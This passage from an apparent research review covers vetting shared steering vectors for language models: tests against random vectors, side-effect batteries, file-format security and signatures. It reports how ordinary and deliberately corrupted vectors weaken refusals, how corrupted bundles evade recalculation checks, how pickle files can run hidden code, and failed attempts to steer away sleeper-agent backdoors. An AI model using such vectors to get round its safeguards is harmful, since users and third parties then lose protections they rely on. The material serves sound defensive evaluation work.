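*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) reports similar comparisons on a broader sample of 109 configurations, covering seven behaviours in four models. On new questions, steering raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average, while the average effect of all three kinds of comparison vector was close to zero. This is good evidence that vectors made from contrastive pairs usually do more than disturb the model. However, an average near zero is expected for the vectors with scrambled labels, because assigning labels by coin toss produces near-copies of the original vector and near-copies of its reverse equally often. The number of scrambled vectors that match the original is more informative,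 but Raj drew only 20 per configuration.

### Vectors that passed the full test

To check that a vector could pass the test, Luo and colleagues also tried vectors with an obvious effect, which was to make the model continue English text in French. With 512 test items and 999 comparison vectors per family, these vectors passed every part of the test in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. In Qwen, even the 26th-lowest of the 512 effects was strongly positive. A vector against toxic language passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen.

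The researchers tested these vectors with a slightly different comparison. They reversed exactly eight pairs in every block of 16, which left no surplus of unreversed pairs. The passes therefore don't prove that the anti-sycophancy vector could have passed under the rules of its own test. None of the three passes held up in a sensitivity check that allowed for a small departure from the coin-toss assumption.

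### Correcting the user or just disagreeing

In the contrastive pairs for the anti-sycophancy vector, the desired answer always began with "No" and the flattering one with "Yes", so the vector could have captured a tendency to say "No". Luo and colleagues tested whether it corrects mistakes or just opposes the user. They wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one from a user who gets the fact wrong and one from a user who gets it right. They tested vectors in Qwen and DeepSeek and scored each model in two ways.

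In all four cases, the vector raised the score when the user was wrong, which is the result a vector's maker would normally advertise. In three of them, it also lowered the score when the user was right, as a general tendency to disagree would. The exception was Qwen under one of the scoring methods, but even there the number of correct answers to mistaken users fell from 51 to 50 out of 64, because the logits moved in the right direction without changing the model's choices.

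### Human raters and judge models

Luo and colleagues also had the models write free-form answers to the same prompts, and three people independently rated the answers. All three agreed on whether each answer got the fact right. When the user was wrong, the vector produced a net gain of 11 correct answers out of 64 in DeepSeek and one in Qwen, and neither model did worse when the user was right. DeepSeek passed this part of the test and Qwen failed it, although Qwen had looked better on the logit scores. Nearly all the answers reached the 64-token limit, so the result applies only to the openings of answers.

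People couldn't rate the hundreds of thousands of answers written under the comparison vectors, so Luo and colleagues planned to have a judge model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, rate them. To be accepted, the judge needed a macro-F1 of at least 0.80 against the human ratings, but it reached only 0.562. A label's F1 score is high only if the judge finds most of the answers that deserve the label and rarely gives it to others. Macro-F1 averages these scores, counting rare labels as much as common ones. The raters had marked 1,141 of 1,368 answers as factually correct, so a judge that marked every answer as correct would agree with them 83% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only about 0.23. After the judge failed, Luo and colleagues treated every result that depended on it as only descriptive.

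Other judge models have done better on other tasks. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), a judge that sorted answers into normal, on-concept and corrupted matched a human annotator 94% of the time. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) uses a judge whose scores had a correlation of 0.58 with human ratings in an earlier check. The five human raters had a correlation of only 0.57 among themselves, which makes matching them less reassuring. A judge that works for one trait may fail for another, so each trait needs its own comparison with human ratings.

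Raj had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol score the model's open-ended answers from 0 to 4, with no human check on the scores. Sycophancy rose from 1.35 with the reversed vector to 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with the vector. Hallucination rose from 1.86 without steering to about 2.08 with either the vector or its reverse, so a vector that had worked on multiple-choice questions didn't control hallucination in open-ended answers.

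### The minimum evidence a vetter should ask for

The evidence should come from a single fixed configuration, and from prompts that the maker did not use to build or tune the vector. It should include at least:

- The spread of effects across prompts, including the share that moved the wrong way, with separate figures for prompts on which the unsteered model behaves badly.
- A comparison with random vectors that disturb neutral text equally. At a threshold of 0.01, this takes at least 100 vectors for one family and 300 per family for three.
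- The effect of the reversed vector, which should push the other way.
- Mirrored prompts that separate the label from simpler explanations, such as users who are right as well as users who are wrong.
- Whole written answers, scored by people or by a judge model that the vetter has checked against people on the same trait.

A vetter who also uses sign-randomised vectors should publish each one's cosine similarity to the real vector alongside the p-value. Calculating these similarities doesn't require running the model again.

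Before rejecting a vector, the vetter should check that the test could have detected a good one. Luo and colleagues built artificial vectors with a known alignment to the direction that most increases the score. In a smaller version of the test, only those with the highest alignment, 0.20, reliably beat all three families on the mean. The real vector's alignment was 0.15, so a useful vector could easily fail. They did not measure how well the worst-case test detects good vectors.

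A vector that meets all these requirements could still be unsafe. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) found that steering can look reliable on standard checks and still compromise safety when the prompts change.

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence mainly concerns one behaviour, one way of making vectors and one layer per model. They discovered the problem with the sign-randomised vectors only after the planned analysis, and the link between cosine and effect comes from a single layer of Qwen3-14B. On a new set of 1,024 factual claims, a vector made in the same way moved the logits as intended in Qwen but not in DeepSeek or Gemma, and it did not reliably improve accuracy in any of the three models.

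## Experiments on unintended effects

Steering vectors often change behaviour unrelated to their labels. For example, a vector for self-awareness made one model about ten times as likely to answer harmful requests. A test of self-awareness would miss this, because its prompts don't include harmful requests.

### Side effects across nine kinds of behaviour

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, steered models towards one goal at a time and measured what happened to their other behaviour. They tested Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 18 datasets in nine categories:

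| Category | What the tests measure |
|---|---|
| Refusal | How often the model complies with harmful requests |
| Implicit bias | Stereotyped answers to multiple-choice questions |
| Explicit bias | Agreement with toxic statements about demographic groups |
| Intrinsic hallucination | Answers that conflict with the text supplied or go beyond it |
| Extrinsic hallucination | Made-up claims in answers to factual questions |
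| Social behaviour | Flattering the user, favouring a brand, claiming human traits, prolonging the conversation |
| Reasoning | Simple questions, expert-level questions and questions about long texts |
| Epistemic integrity | Belief in common misconceptions, and changing a user's opinion when asked to rephrase it |
| Normative judgement | Answers to moral dilemmas, and agreement with left- or right-leaning opinions |

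Siu and colleagues steered models toward five goals: reducing each kind of hallucination, reducing each kind of bias, and stopping the model from refusing harmful requests. They included the last goal to study how a model's safeguards are connected to its other behaviour. They compared five steering methods, three of which add a vector. The two methods that worked best against refusals don't add one, so the refusal results are weaker evidence about shared vectors.

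For each method, they chose the layer and strength that worked best on separate validation prompts. They discarded any setting that changed the model's next-token probabilities on everyday instructions by a KL divergence of more than 0.1, about the same limit that Luo and colleagues used in SteerCheck.

They measured success by how much of the gap to a perfect score the steering closed. If a score rises from 60% to 70%, the steering has closed a quarter of the gap, so its effectiveness is 0.25. They called the side effects entanglement and calculated it from the changes Δ in the *n* scores outside the target category:

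entanglement = √((Δ₁² + Δ₂² + … + Δₙ²)/*n*).

If three other scores change by 0, +6 and −12 points, entanglement is √(180/3), or about 7.7 points. Squaring removes the sign, so an improvement counts as much as a loss of the same size. A vetter therefore needs to see the individual changes too.

Steering changed social behaviour and normative judgement most, whatever its goal. Their entanglement was above 10 points in Llama and about 5 in the other two models. For reasoning it stayed below 2, so a developer who tested a steered model only on exam questions would find almost no damage.

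Suppressing refusals had the widest side effects. Almost every category changed, and the models flattered users more and tried harder to prolong conversations. Across all the experiments, scores for social behaviour fell by up to 76%. Suppressing refusals also lowered scores on moral dilemmas by up to 26%, with severe losses in Llama and negligible ones in Qwen.

Successful steering against hallucination usually had few side effects. The main exception was political opinion, which shifted by up to 28% to the left in one model and 25% to the right in another. In Gemma, four of the five methods made hallucination worse on balance. Steering against bias closed less than 20% of the gap but changed hallucination rates in Gemma and Qwen.

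Methods with the same goal also had different side effects. In Llama, two methods reduced extrinsic hallucination by similar amounts, but one reduced intrinsic hallucination while the other increased it.

Siu and colleagues could reduce the side effects but not eliminate them. When they dropped the limit on disturbance, entanglement often more than doubled. Steering only on prompts that resembled the target type usually lowered it again. But when they steered Llama this way against intrinsic hallucination, it still became more biased and answered more harmful requests.

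They hypothesize that the cause is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts must overlap. Suppose a toy model has two-dimensional activations and represents three concepts by directions 120 degrees apart. Each pair of directions has a cosine of −0.5, so pushing the activation 2 units along one direction also moves it −1 unit along each of the others.

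### How ordinary vectors weaken or strengthen refusals

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested vectors for traits with no explicit link to refusal, including openness, sycophancy, self-awareness, opposition to LGBTQ rights and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. They made the vectors by averaging contrastive pairs that nobody had tampered with. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) examines the separate danger of tampering.

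The researchers gave six models harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and measured the attack success rate, the share of requests that produced an unsafe answer. They presented the requests alone and inside two known jailbreak templates, which are standard wordings that people use to get around refusals. The steering strengths ranged from −1.5 to 1.5.

Li and colleagues report that steering raised attack success by as much as 57 percentage points and lowered it by as much as 50. With the self-awareness vector, the rate in Qwen 14B rose from 4% to 42% without a template and reached 80% with one. Most changes were much smaller. The table shows the average size of the change in percentage points over all vectors and strengths, counting rises and falls alike.

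| Model | No template | Template A | Template B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 3.7 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.5 | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 4.2 | 5.6 | 4.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.9 | 13.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.3 | 20.6 | 15.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 2.2 | 12.7 | 17.9 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the effect grows with model size, but their evidence is mixed. Qwen is the only family they tested at several sizes, and its 32B model changed less than the 14B model under template A. Without a template, the larger Qwen models changed no more than the smallest. The same strength may also disturb some models more than others. In a follow-up, *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) halved the training strength for Qwen 14B because its activations were larger at the chosen layer.

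Earlier research had found a direction in a model's activations that strongly influences whether it refuses. To explain why unrelated vectors affect refusals, Li and colleagues compared each steering vector with this refusal direction. Vectors that pointed partly against it, such as those for sycophancy and self-awareness, made models answer harmful requests more often, while those that pointed partly along it, such as the one for coordinating with other AI systems, had the opposite effect. Under template A, the correlation between overlap with the refusal direction and attack success was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five models, but the smallest model, Qwen 3B, showed no relationship.

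The researchers then removed the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction. This shrank the changes in attack success by only 11% on average in Qwen 3B and by 15% to 25% in the other models, so the overlap doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on several directions, or that later layers recreate the removed part. A vetter can therefore treat a strong overlap as a warning, but shouldn't approve a vector just because it has none.

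Steering can also make a model refuse harmless requests. In the Qwen models, the vector for opposing LGBTQ rights pointed along the refusal direction and sharply increased these refusals. It also reduced answers to harmful requests, so a checker who tested only harmful requests would have recorded the vector as a safety improvement.

Li and Kasneci report that several other studies have found that steering meant to be harmless can weaken a model's safeguards. In their own study, they tested vectors for three traits under a range of jailbreak attacks. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 12.5%, but the worst-case rate rose from 4.7% to 51.2%.

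Li and Kasneci also trained a correction for such vectors that removes the part responsible for the safety loss while preserving the intended effect and avoiding extra wrongful refusals. It lowered Llama's worst case to 8.3%, and in two Qwen models it lowered the worst case below that of the unsteered model. A maker whose vector fails a safety test could therefore correct it and resubmit it, but the checker would have to repeat the other tests too, because the corrected file is a new vector.

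### Damage that multiple-choice tests miss

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has hidden in a model so that it appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. In November 2026, *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, described an attempt to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by steering. They took their steering direction from Anthropic's *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, which described a probe (a simple classifier that reads a model's activations) for detecting such behaviour.

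Steering along the probe's direction was no better at disabling the backdoor than steering along random directions. A direction made from the trigger itself worked better, but an ordinary user wouldn't know the trigger. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor in every model of a family without breaking the model.

At least two things could explain the probe's failure. Anthropic had warned that the signal its probe detected might partly come from the way its researchers had inserted their backdoors, so it may have been weaker in the 16 models. A direction can also be useful for reading a model's state but not for changing it, because later layers may not use the number that the probe reads. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared the two uses for three concepts in three models and concluded that nobody should reuse a probe's direction for steering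 without testing how well it steers. Labeling a direction a "backdoor remover" therefore requires evidence that it removes backdoors, even if the direction comes from a successful detector.

Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to written answers. A written answer has hundreds of tokens, each dependent on the ones before it, so a small disturbance can build up into repetition or nonsense. Research on steering often doesn't test written answers. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), for example, uses only multiple-choice questions and acknowledges that vectors that steer well might make the model's writing less fluent.

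Testing one capability doesn't show whether steering has harmed another. *CounterSteer* (2026) describes a vector that helps a model ignore malicious instructions hidden in the documents it reads. When the vector acted on the text of test questions, arithmetic scores didn't change, but multiple-choice scores fell by 10.8 points and scores for following instructions fell by 15.2.

*CounterSteer* also found that random vectors of equal magnitude caused a substantial part of the performance loss on ordinary tasks. Knowing the cause helps the maker decide what to change, though it makes no difference to the user. A lower strength may help if random vectors do as much damage as the steering vector, whereas damage specific to the steering vector calls for different contrastive pairs or a correction like Li and Kasneci's. The comparison needs many random vectors, because the attack success rate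 in *CounterSteer* ranged from 0% to 47.7% depending on the random vector.

### A test battery for unintended effects

Even the 18 datasets of Siu and colleagues leave gaps. Their nine categories don't include wrongful refusals or fluency, and they measure long inputs only through reasoning questions. A vetter needs at least these seven tests:

| Test | Prompts | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful requests | Harmful requests, alone and inside known jailbreak templates | Share answered, on average and for the worst template |
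| Wrongful refusal | Everyday requests, and harmless ones that sound dangerous | Share refused |
| Factual accuracy | Questions with known answers, with and without a source text | Wrong answers, and failures to admit that the answer is missing |
| Bias | Stereotypes, toxic statements and political opinions | Each score separately, with the direction of change |
| Fluency | Requests for several paragraphs of text | Readability and repetition |
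| Languages | A sample of the other tests in each language the users write in | The same measures for each language |
| Long conversations | Conversations of many turns | Early and late replies separately, including flattery and attempts to prolong the chat |

The last two tests rest more on reasoning than on experiments. The main benchmarks in these studies are in English, so they are little help to someone who plans to use a vector in Hindi. Siu and colleagues found that steering had little effect on reasoning about long texts, but in a long conversation the model's input also includes its own steered replies. If the vector makes each reply slightly more flattering, the flattery could build up until the twentieth reply is much worse than the first.

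The checker should run every test without steering, at the recommended strength, and at one strength above and one below it. For a vector with a recommended strength of 1, this might mean 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Users often adjust the strength, and the neighbouring values show whether a small adjustment would make the test results much worse.

The unsteered comparison needs to use exactly the same model file as the steered run. According to Harabor and colleagues, more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has altered them to stop refusing requests. A vector may look harmless on such a model only because the model already refused few requests without steering.

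Using the same prompts with and without steering makes the comparison more precise. Let *b* be the number of prompts on which steering made the answer worse, *c* the number on which it made the answer better, and *n* the total. The net loss and its approximate standard error are

loss = (*b* − *c*)/*n*  and  standard error ≈ √(*b* + *c*)/*n*.

Suppose that, out of 100 harmless requests, a steered model refuses 6 that the unsteered model answered and answers 2 that the unsteered model refused. The net loss is 4 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.8. The 95% margin is roughly twice the standard error, or 5.5 points, so the loss could easily be due to chance. With the same proportions in 400 requests, the margin falls to about 2.8 points, and the loss is unlikely to be due to chance.

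Seven tests at three strengths give 21 comparisons with the unsteered model. If the comparisons were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless vector would trigger at least one 66% of the time. The true figure is lower because results at neighbouring strengths are related, but a checker should still confirm any apparent loss on new prompts before rejecting a vector.

### Which losses are acceptable

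How much a loss matters depends on how the model is used. A novelist using the nihilism vector may not care if the model gets more dates wrong, but will notice clumsy prose at once. A pharmacy could tolerate stiff prose from its assistant, but not more factual errors. For a customer-service team, wrongful refusals may be the most damaging failure. A political shift that this team would never notice could disqualify the vector for a news site.

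Some side effects of a steering vector harm people who didn't choose it. A novelist may accept worse prose from a steered model, but if the vector also makes the model more likely to help with fraud, other people bear that risk without having agreed to it. This is a reason to set a common limit on compliance with harmful requests for every vector offered through a public service, whatever its purpose.

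Testing against such a limit can prevent a company from weakening its model's refusals by accident. A company that adds a "warm and open" vector to its chatbot doesn't want this effect and may not know about it. Vetting is unlikely to stop determined attackers, because anyone who wants an open-weight model without refusals can download one. Security researchers who want a less restricted model could still use the vector, as long as its record includes the effect on refusals.

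Vetters should publish the scores before and after steering as well as the difference. Siu and colleagues prefer absolute changes because relative ones can make a trivial loss look enormous, but the ratio also matters for rare, serious failures. In Li and Kasneci's Llama tests, the average attack success rate rose by 11 points, which was an eightfold increase.

### Whether a hobbyist's vector needs the full battery

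Computing takes up little of the time needed to test a vector, although a hobbyist who made one in an evening might reasonably object to spending a week on the tests. Seven tests of 300 prompts, each run without steering and at three strengths, require 8,400 answers. At 200 tokens per answer, that is about 1.7 million tokens. A machine producing 1,000 tokens per second would generate them in under half an hour. Long conversations and scoring would take additional time.

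People's time costs more, because someone has to write the prompts, translate them and check the judge model against human ratings for each test. If three people each spend a minute on 300 answers, the ratings alone take 15 hours. But the same prompts and ratings can be reused for many vectors, and the unsteered answers, a quarter of the total, stay valid for every vector made for the same model file.

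A short screen would suit a vector with few users better than the full battery. The maker could run 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests with and without steering, and read 20 long answers. A jump in attack success from 4% to 42% would be obvious in this sample, but a rise from 4% to 7% would probably go unnoticed. The maker should list the skipped tests alongside the results so that nobody mistakes the screen for the full battery.

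The full battery of tests makes more sense once many people depend on the vector or a company wants to use it in a public service. Download counts are an imperfect measure of how many people a vector affects, because a company can download it once and use it in a service with a million customers.

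## How vectors are shared and which security checks are missing

A test result applies only to the file the checker tested, so someone who downloads a steering vector needs to know that it is the same file. They also need to know that opening it won't run hidden code. The common steering tools offer little help with either. Even a genuine, harmless-looking file can contain a vector that weakens a model's safeguards.

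### How a vector gets from maker to user

People who make steering vectors write their own contrastive pairs or take them from a dataset on Hugging Face. They then use a library to run the pairs through a model and save the resulting vector. Popular libraries include repeng, by Theia Vogel, and steering-vectors, by Daniel Tan and David Chanin. Both are free on PyPI, the main public repository of Python packages, and both can fetch models and datasets from Hugging Face by name.

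Many makers upload their finished vectors to Hugging Face. Aidakhmetov and colleagues found ready-to-load vectors there for several open-weight models, including Llama 3, Mistral Large and Qwen 1.5. llama.cpp loads a vector through the launch option `--control-vector`. EasySteer, the framework by Xu and colleagues, accepts several vectors at once. Its sample program applies three files to the same layer, one at strength 0.5 and two at −0.5.

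Users can also alter a vector before applying it. The steering library *saklas* has commands to merge vectors and to convert a vector to llama.cpp's format. A later release can also adapt a vector to a model other than the one it was made for. Merging or adapting a vector produces a new one that earlier tests don't cover.

Aidakhmetov and colleagues note that this channel is still small compared with the sharing of whole models. Shared vectors are hard to count because Hugging Face has no single place for them. Some makers upload them as datasets and others as models, and *saklas* labels its uploads as adapters. GitHub stars, which users give to bookmark software they like, provide a rough idea of interest in the tools. EasySteer, by Xu and colleagues, had 258 stars in May 2026. *saklas* had three in June, according to its ecosyste.ms page. Stars don't measure how many people load a shared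 vector, or how many customers a company serves with one.

### An audit of eight steering tools

The October 2026 preprint *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit* audits eight steering tools. It finds that none checks a file's signature or integrity, and it marks four as able to run code when they load a vector.

| Tool | File format listed in the audit | Marked as able to run code on loading |
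|---|---|---|
| steering-vectors | Pickle (.pt) | Yes |
| pyreft | Pickle | Yes |
| vLLM-Lens | JSON or pickle | Yes |
| EasySteer | GGUF or JSON | Yes |
| rotalabs-steer | JSON and PyTorch (.pt) | No |
| repeng | GGUF | No |
| llama.cpp | GGUF | No |
| IBM activation-steering | JSON | No |

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call other functions. Opening a malicious pickle file could delete the user's documents or steal their passwords before the model generates any text. JSON (a plain-text format) and GGUF (the format llama.cpp uses) store data without such instructions.

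The last column should therefore follow from the formats, but in two rows it doesn't. EasySteer has a "yes" although neither of its listed formats can run code, and rotalabs-steer has a "no" although PyTorch's .pt files are based on pickle. The preprint describes the four marked tools as "pickle-based", which contradicts its own entry for EasySteer.

The paper by Xu and colleagues only partly resolves this. Their sample program loads GGUF files, which supports the table's list of formats. But for vectors that are trained rather than averaged, they adapted code from pyreft, which the audit lists as using pickle. EasySteer may therefore have the same weakness, but neither paper shows that it does.

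The entry for rotalabs-steer could be correct if the tool opens its files safely. Since version 2.6, PyTorch has by default blocked .pt files from running arbitrary code when they are loaded, although a program can switch this protection off. The same default might make the "yes" for steering-vectors out of date. The audit's table doesn't give version numbers, so the count of four is provisional. Loading a harmless test file that tries to run a command would show whether each tool lets such files run code.

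No tool checks signatures or file integrity, whatever the file format, and Xu and colleagues mention no such checks in their description of EasySteer. Users still have some protection. For example, Hugging Face keeps a version history, and *saklas* lets users pin an installation to one exact version so that a later upload can't silently replace it.

Other criticisms in the audit are less convincing. The auditors fault every tool for letting a vector change the activations at any layer, but steering tools are designed to do this. They also object that seven of the eight tools can access files on the computer, which a tool needs to do to load a vector. The lack of a limit on a vector's size is a more reasonable complaint, since an oversized vector can ruin the model's text.

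### What a hash proves

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file's contents. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces a hash of 64 characters, and changing one number in a vector gives a completely different hash. If the hash of a downloaded file matches the published hash, the file is almost certainly identical to the original.

A published hash protects the user only if an attacker who changes the vector can't change the hash too. Each *saklas* bundle has a manifest that lists the hashes of its other files, but it is in the same folder as the vector, so someone who takes over the maker's account can replace both. The hashes will still reveal a damaged download. *saklas* also installs collections that have no manifest and writes one for them, but those hashes can only record what the user received.

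Hashes are most useful to vetters for identifying what they tested. An audit record with the hashes of the vector and the model file identifies the exact versions the results apply to. A mismatch doesn't always mean tampering, because the same numbers have different hashes in GGUF and in safetensors, another common format, and recalculating a vector on a different graphics processor can change the last few digits.

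A matching hash also doesn't guarantee the same steering effect, even at the same nominal strength, because the steering software may have changed. Version 1.4 of *saklas* added the vector to the activation and then restored the activation's original length, while version 3.0.2 rotated the activation towards the vector by default. An audit record should therefore include the steering tool's version and settings.

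### What a signature proves

The maker of a file signs it with a private key, a secret number that only they should have. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this file. An attacker who gains control of the maker's uploads can replace a hash stored in the same folder, but can't forge a signature without the private key.

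The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, supports a tool for signing AI models. The tool hashes every file in a model's folder and signs the list of hashes, so replacing any file invalidates the signature. The same method would work for a bundle, tying the vector to its contrastive pairs and recommended configuration.

A signature on a vector file doesn't show that the signer is competent or honest. A stranger can create a key in seconds, and a well-meaning maker can sign a vector without knowing that it weakens refusals. Signatures are more informative when users already know the signer, or when a vetter signs the test results as well as the file.

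PyPI's signed record for version 3.0.2 of *saklas* identifies the GitHub project, the exact version of the source code and the automated process that built the package. It covers the software but not the vectors that people later download with it. The project has since changed its name, and its final release under the old name has no such record, according to the PyPI notice *saklas is now drowse.ai*. PyPI describes itself there as "a repository for distributing packages, not a service for auditing them".

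### What a safe format and a malware scan prove

File formats such as safetensors and GGUF store numbers and descriptive information. Opening one of these files won't run code unless the program that reads it has a bug. A user who accepts only these formats avoids the main danger of pickle without having to trust the file's maker.

Hugging Face also scans uploaded files for malware and inspects pickle files for suspicious instructions. A clean scan means the scanner recognised nothing dangerous, so new or well-disguised code may get through. *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit* claims that these scans do little to stop code hidden in pickle files, but it doesn't measure how often they fail.

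None of these checks shows how the steered model will behave. The toy model's "formal tone" vector also reduced caution. Its maker could still save it in a safe format, publish its hash and sign it, and a malware scanner would flag nothing because the vector is only two ordinary numbers.

File checks are still worth having because they address dangers that behavioural tests don't. Testing a vector thoroughly doesn't protect a user who receives a different file, and malware in the file puts the vetter's own computer at risk. A steering tool could refuse pickle files and compare hashes automatically, with almost no effort from the user.

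### Why vetters must test harmful requests

Users can confirm that a vector came from its contrastive text pairs by recalculating it, but only if the maker shares the pairs, which many don't. *saklas* makes this easy by allowing bundles that contain only the pairs, so each user's computer calculates the vector. But in June 2026, Aidakhmetov and colleagues showed that a corrupted bundle can still weaken a model's refusals after passing this recalculation, a reading of its texts and a harmless demonstration.

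Researchers who tested corrupted vectors conclude that anyone who verifies a shared vector must also test it on harmful requests. In their experiments, corrupted vectors made models answer between 20% and 55% of such requests. Even a small test would usually reveal this. If a steered model answers 20% of harmful requests, the chance that it refuses all of 20 randomly chosen ones is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%.

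A steered model can answer some harmful requests even if nobody tampered with the bundle. With untampered vectors for the same traits, models answered fewer than 11% of harmful requests in seven of the eight cases and 25% in the other. If the steered model answers many more harmful requests than the unsteered one, a user should avoid the vector whether the cause is sabotage or accident. The cause matters more to a platform deciding whether to suspend the maker.

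### Removing the part of a vector that weakens refusals

Aidakhmetov and colleagues also tested a defence. They compared a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests to estimate the direction associated with loss of refusal, and then removed the part of the steering vector that lay along it. If *r* is this direction, scaled to length 1, the repaired vector is

*v*ᵣₑₚ = *v* − (*v* · *r*)*r*,

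where *v* · *r* measures how far *v* extends along *r*. In the toy model, the second number tracks caution, so the direction of lost caution is *r* = (0, −1). For *v* = (2, −1), *v* · *r* is 1, and subtracting (0, −1) leaves (2, 0). The repaired vector still makes answers more formal but no longer makes them less cautious.

On average, the repair recovered about 82% of the protection that the model had lost. If a model answered 5% of harmful requests with an uncorrupted vector and 45% with a corrupted one, a repair of this size would lower the rate to about 12%, still more than double the original 5%.

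The repair had little effect on the traits the vectors were meant to produce. The share of answers to harmless prompts that showed the trait changed by at most 9 percentage points. The repair also made little difference to uncorrupted vectors in seven of the eight cases, so a cautious user could apply it without first checking whether a bundle was corrupt.

A platform could instead reject any vector that overlaps too much with the loss-of-refusal direction. Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested this on the trait for which corruption had done the most damage in Llama. They assumed the attacker knew the limit and tried to stay below it. When they rejected vectors with a cosine above 0.10, the attacker regained only 3% of the lost effect. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one trait in one model.

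The 82% figure also seems to conflict with the results of Li and colleagues, who removed a similar direction from uncorrupted vectors and reduced the changes in attack success by at most a quarter on average. Perhaps the corrupted vectors weakened refusals mainly along this direction, whereas accidental side effects also work through others. The studies also used different models and measures. A repair designed for sabotage may not fix an uncorrupted vector that has a bad side effect.

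Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested only Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and larger models may represent refusal differently. They also studied only one kind of harm. A vector that made a model's political answers more one-sided might not affect the loss-of-refusal direction. To repair that vector in the same way, a defender would first have to suspect a political slant and then find the direction responsible.

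### Making vectors from partly corrupted data

Contrastive pairs can also be wrong by accident, for example when the program that generates them makes mistakes. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, from March 2026, measures the effect of such errors. The researchers calculated vectors for six behaviours, including power-seeking and survival instinct, from 800 pairs each. They replaced some pairs with random text, swapped the labels in others, or inserted pairs for a different behaviour. They tested the resulting vectors in three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters.

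Steering towards the intended behaviour usually survived when up to 10% or 20% of the pairs were bad. Swapped labels do limited damage because each reversed pair cancels a correct one, as in SteerCheck's sign-randomised vectors. With a fraction *p* of the pairs reversed, the vector becomes on average

(1 − *p*)*v* − *pv* = (1 − 2*p*)*v*.

With 20% of the labels reversed, the vector keeps its direction but loses 40% of its length. A user can largely correct this by increasing the steering strength. In the experiments, reversing labels also affected length much more than direction.

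Pairs for a different behaviour cause more trouble because they change the vector's direction. If *w* is the vector for the other behaviour, the result is

(1 − *p*)*v* + *pw*.

Increasing the strength now amplifies both the intended behaviour and the unwanted one. The researchers warn that the unwanted behaviour may go unnoticed because the intended one hardly changes. Scores on a test of 100 general-knowledge questions barely changed either. A vetter would therefore have to test for other behaviours directly, as in the battery for unintended effects.

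The researchers tried to limit the damage by replacing the ordinary average with a robust one, which gives less weight to unusual data. The method that worked best, by Lee and Valiant, uses the ordinary average to find the centre of the data. It then gives points outside a central region less weight the farther out they are, and averages again. Suppose five texts give values of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 18 for one of the numbers in an activation. Their ordinary average is 6, but if the last value counts only a fifth as much as the others, the average falls to about 3.7.

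The Lee–Valiant method restored performance almost to the level achieved with clean data when the bad pairs contained random text or swapped labels, unless the corruption was very heavy. It also usually helped when the bad pairs came from a behaviour whose vector pointed in roughly the opposite direction. It barely changed results when the data was clean, so vector makers could use it routinely.

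The Lee–Valiant method was less reliable when the two behaviours were similar. When power-seeking pairs were mixed into a wealth-seeking dataset, it misclassified some genuine pairs as bad and moved the vector closer to power-seeking. Most other robust averages did little better than the ordinary one, perhaps because activations have more dimensions than the datasets have pairs. Even with a larger dataset of about 8,000 pairs, though, the Lee–Valiant method removed only part of the corruption's effect.

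Robust averaging also depends on most of the pairs being sound. That is a reasonable assumption for a dataset with many independent contributors, or one generated by a program that makes occasional errors, but not for a bundle from a single stranger, who could have altered every pair. Anyone vetting such a bundle has to rely on tests of the steered model.

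## How users and communities judge steered models

Tests can show whether a steering vector does what its label says, but not whether the result is desirable. A vector labelled "less deferential", for example, makes a model quicker to contradict its user. Suppose that in tests the steered model corrects 20 more of every 100 false statements but also disputes 8 more of every 100 true ones. A school might reject the vector because the model would more often tell pupils they are wrong when they are right. A security team might accept it because a missed flaw can do far more harm than a minute lost to a false alarm. Fiction writers might ignore both numbers and judge the vector by whether their characters now talk back convincingly.

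People already share steering vectors that could reduce sycophancy. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that ready-made persona vectors from Hugging Face rivalled vectors built specifically against it. IBM's steering toolkit (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, *AI Steerability 360*, 2026) includes an example in which a user who claims to be a renowned researcher asks Llama 2 7B whether it agrees with a claim about the field. The unsteered model agrees, while the steered model replies that it has no personal opinions and that experts have reached no consensus. Miehling and colleagues call the steered answer "more balanced". A school might agree, but the answer would not help a security team that needed a verdict.

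### Why approval ratings favour deference

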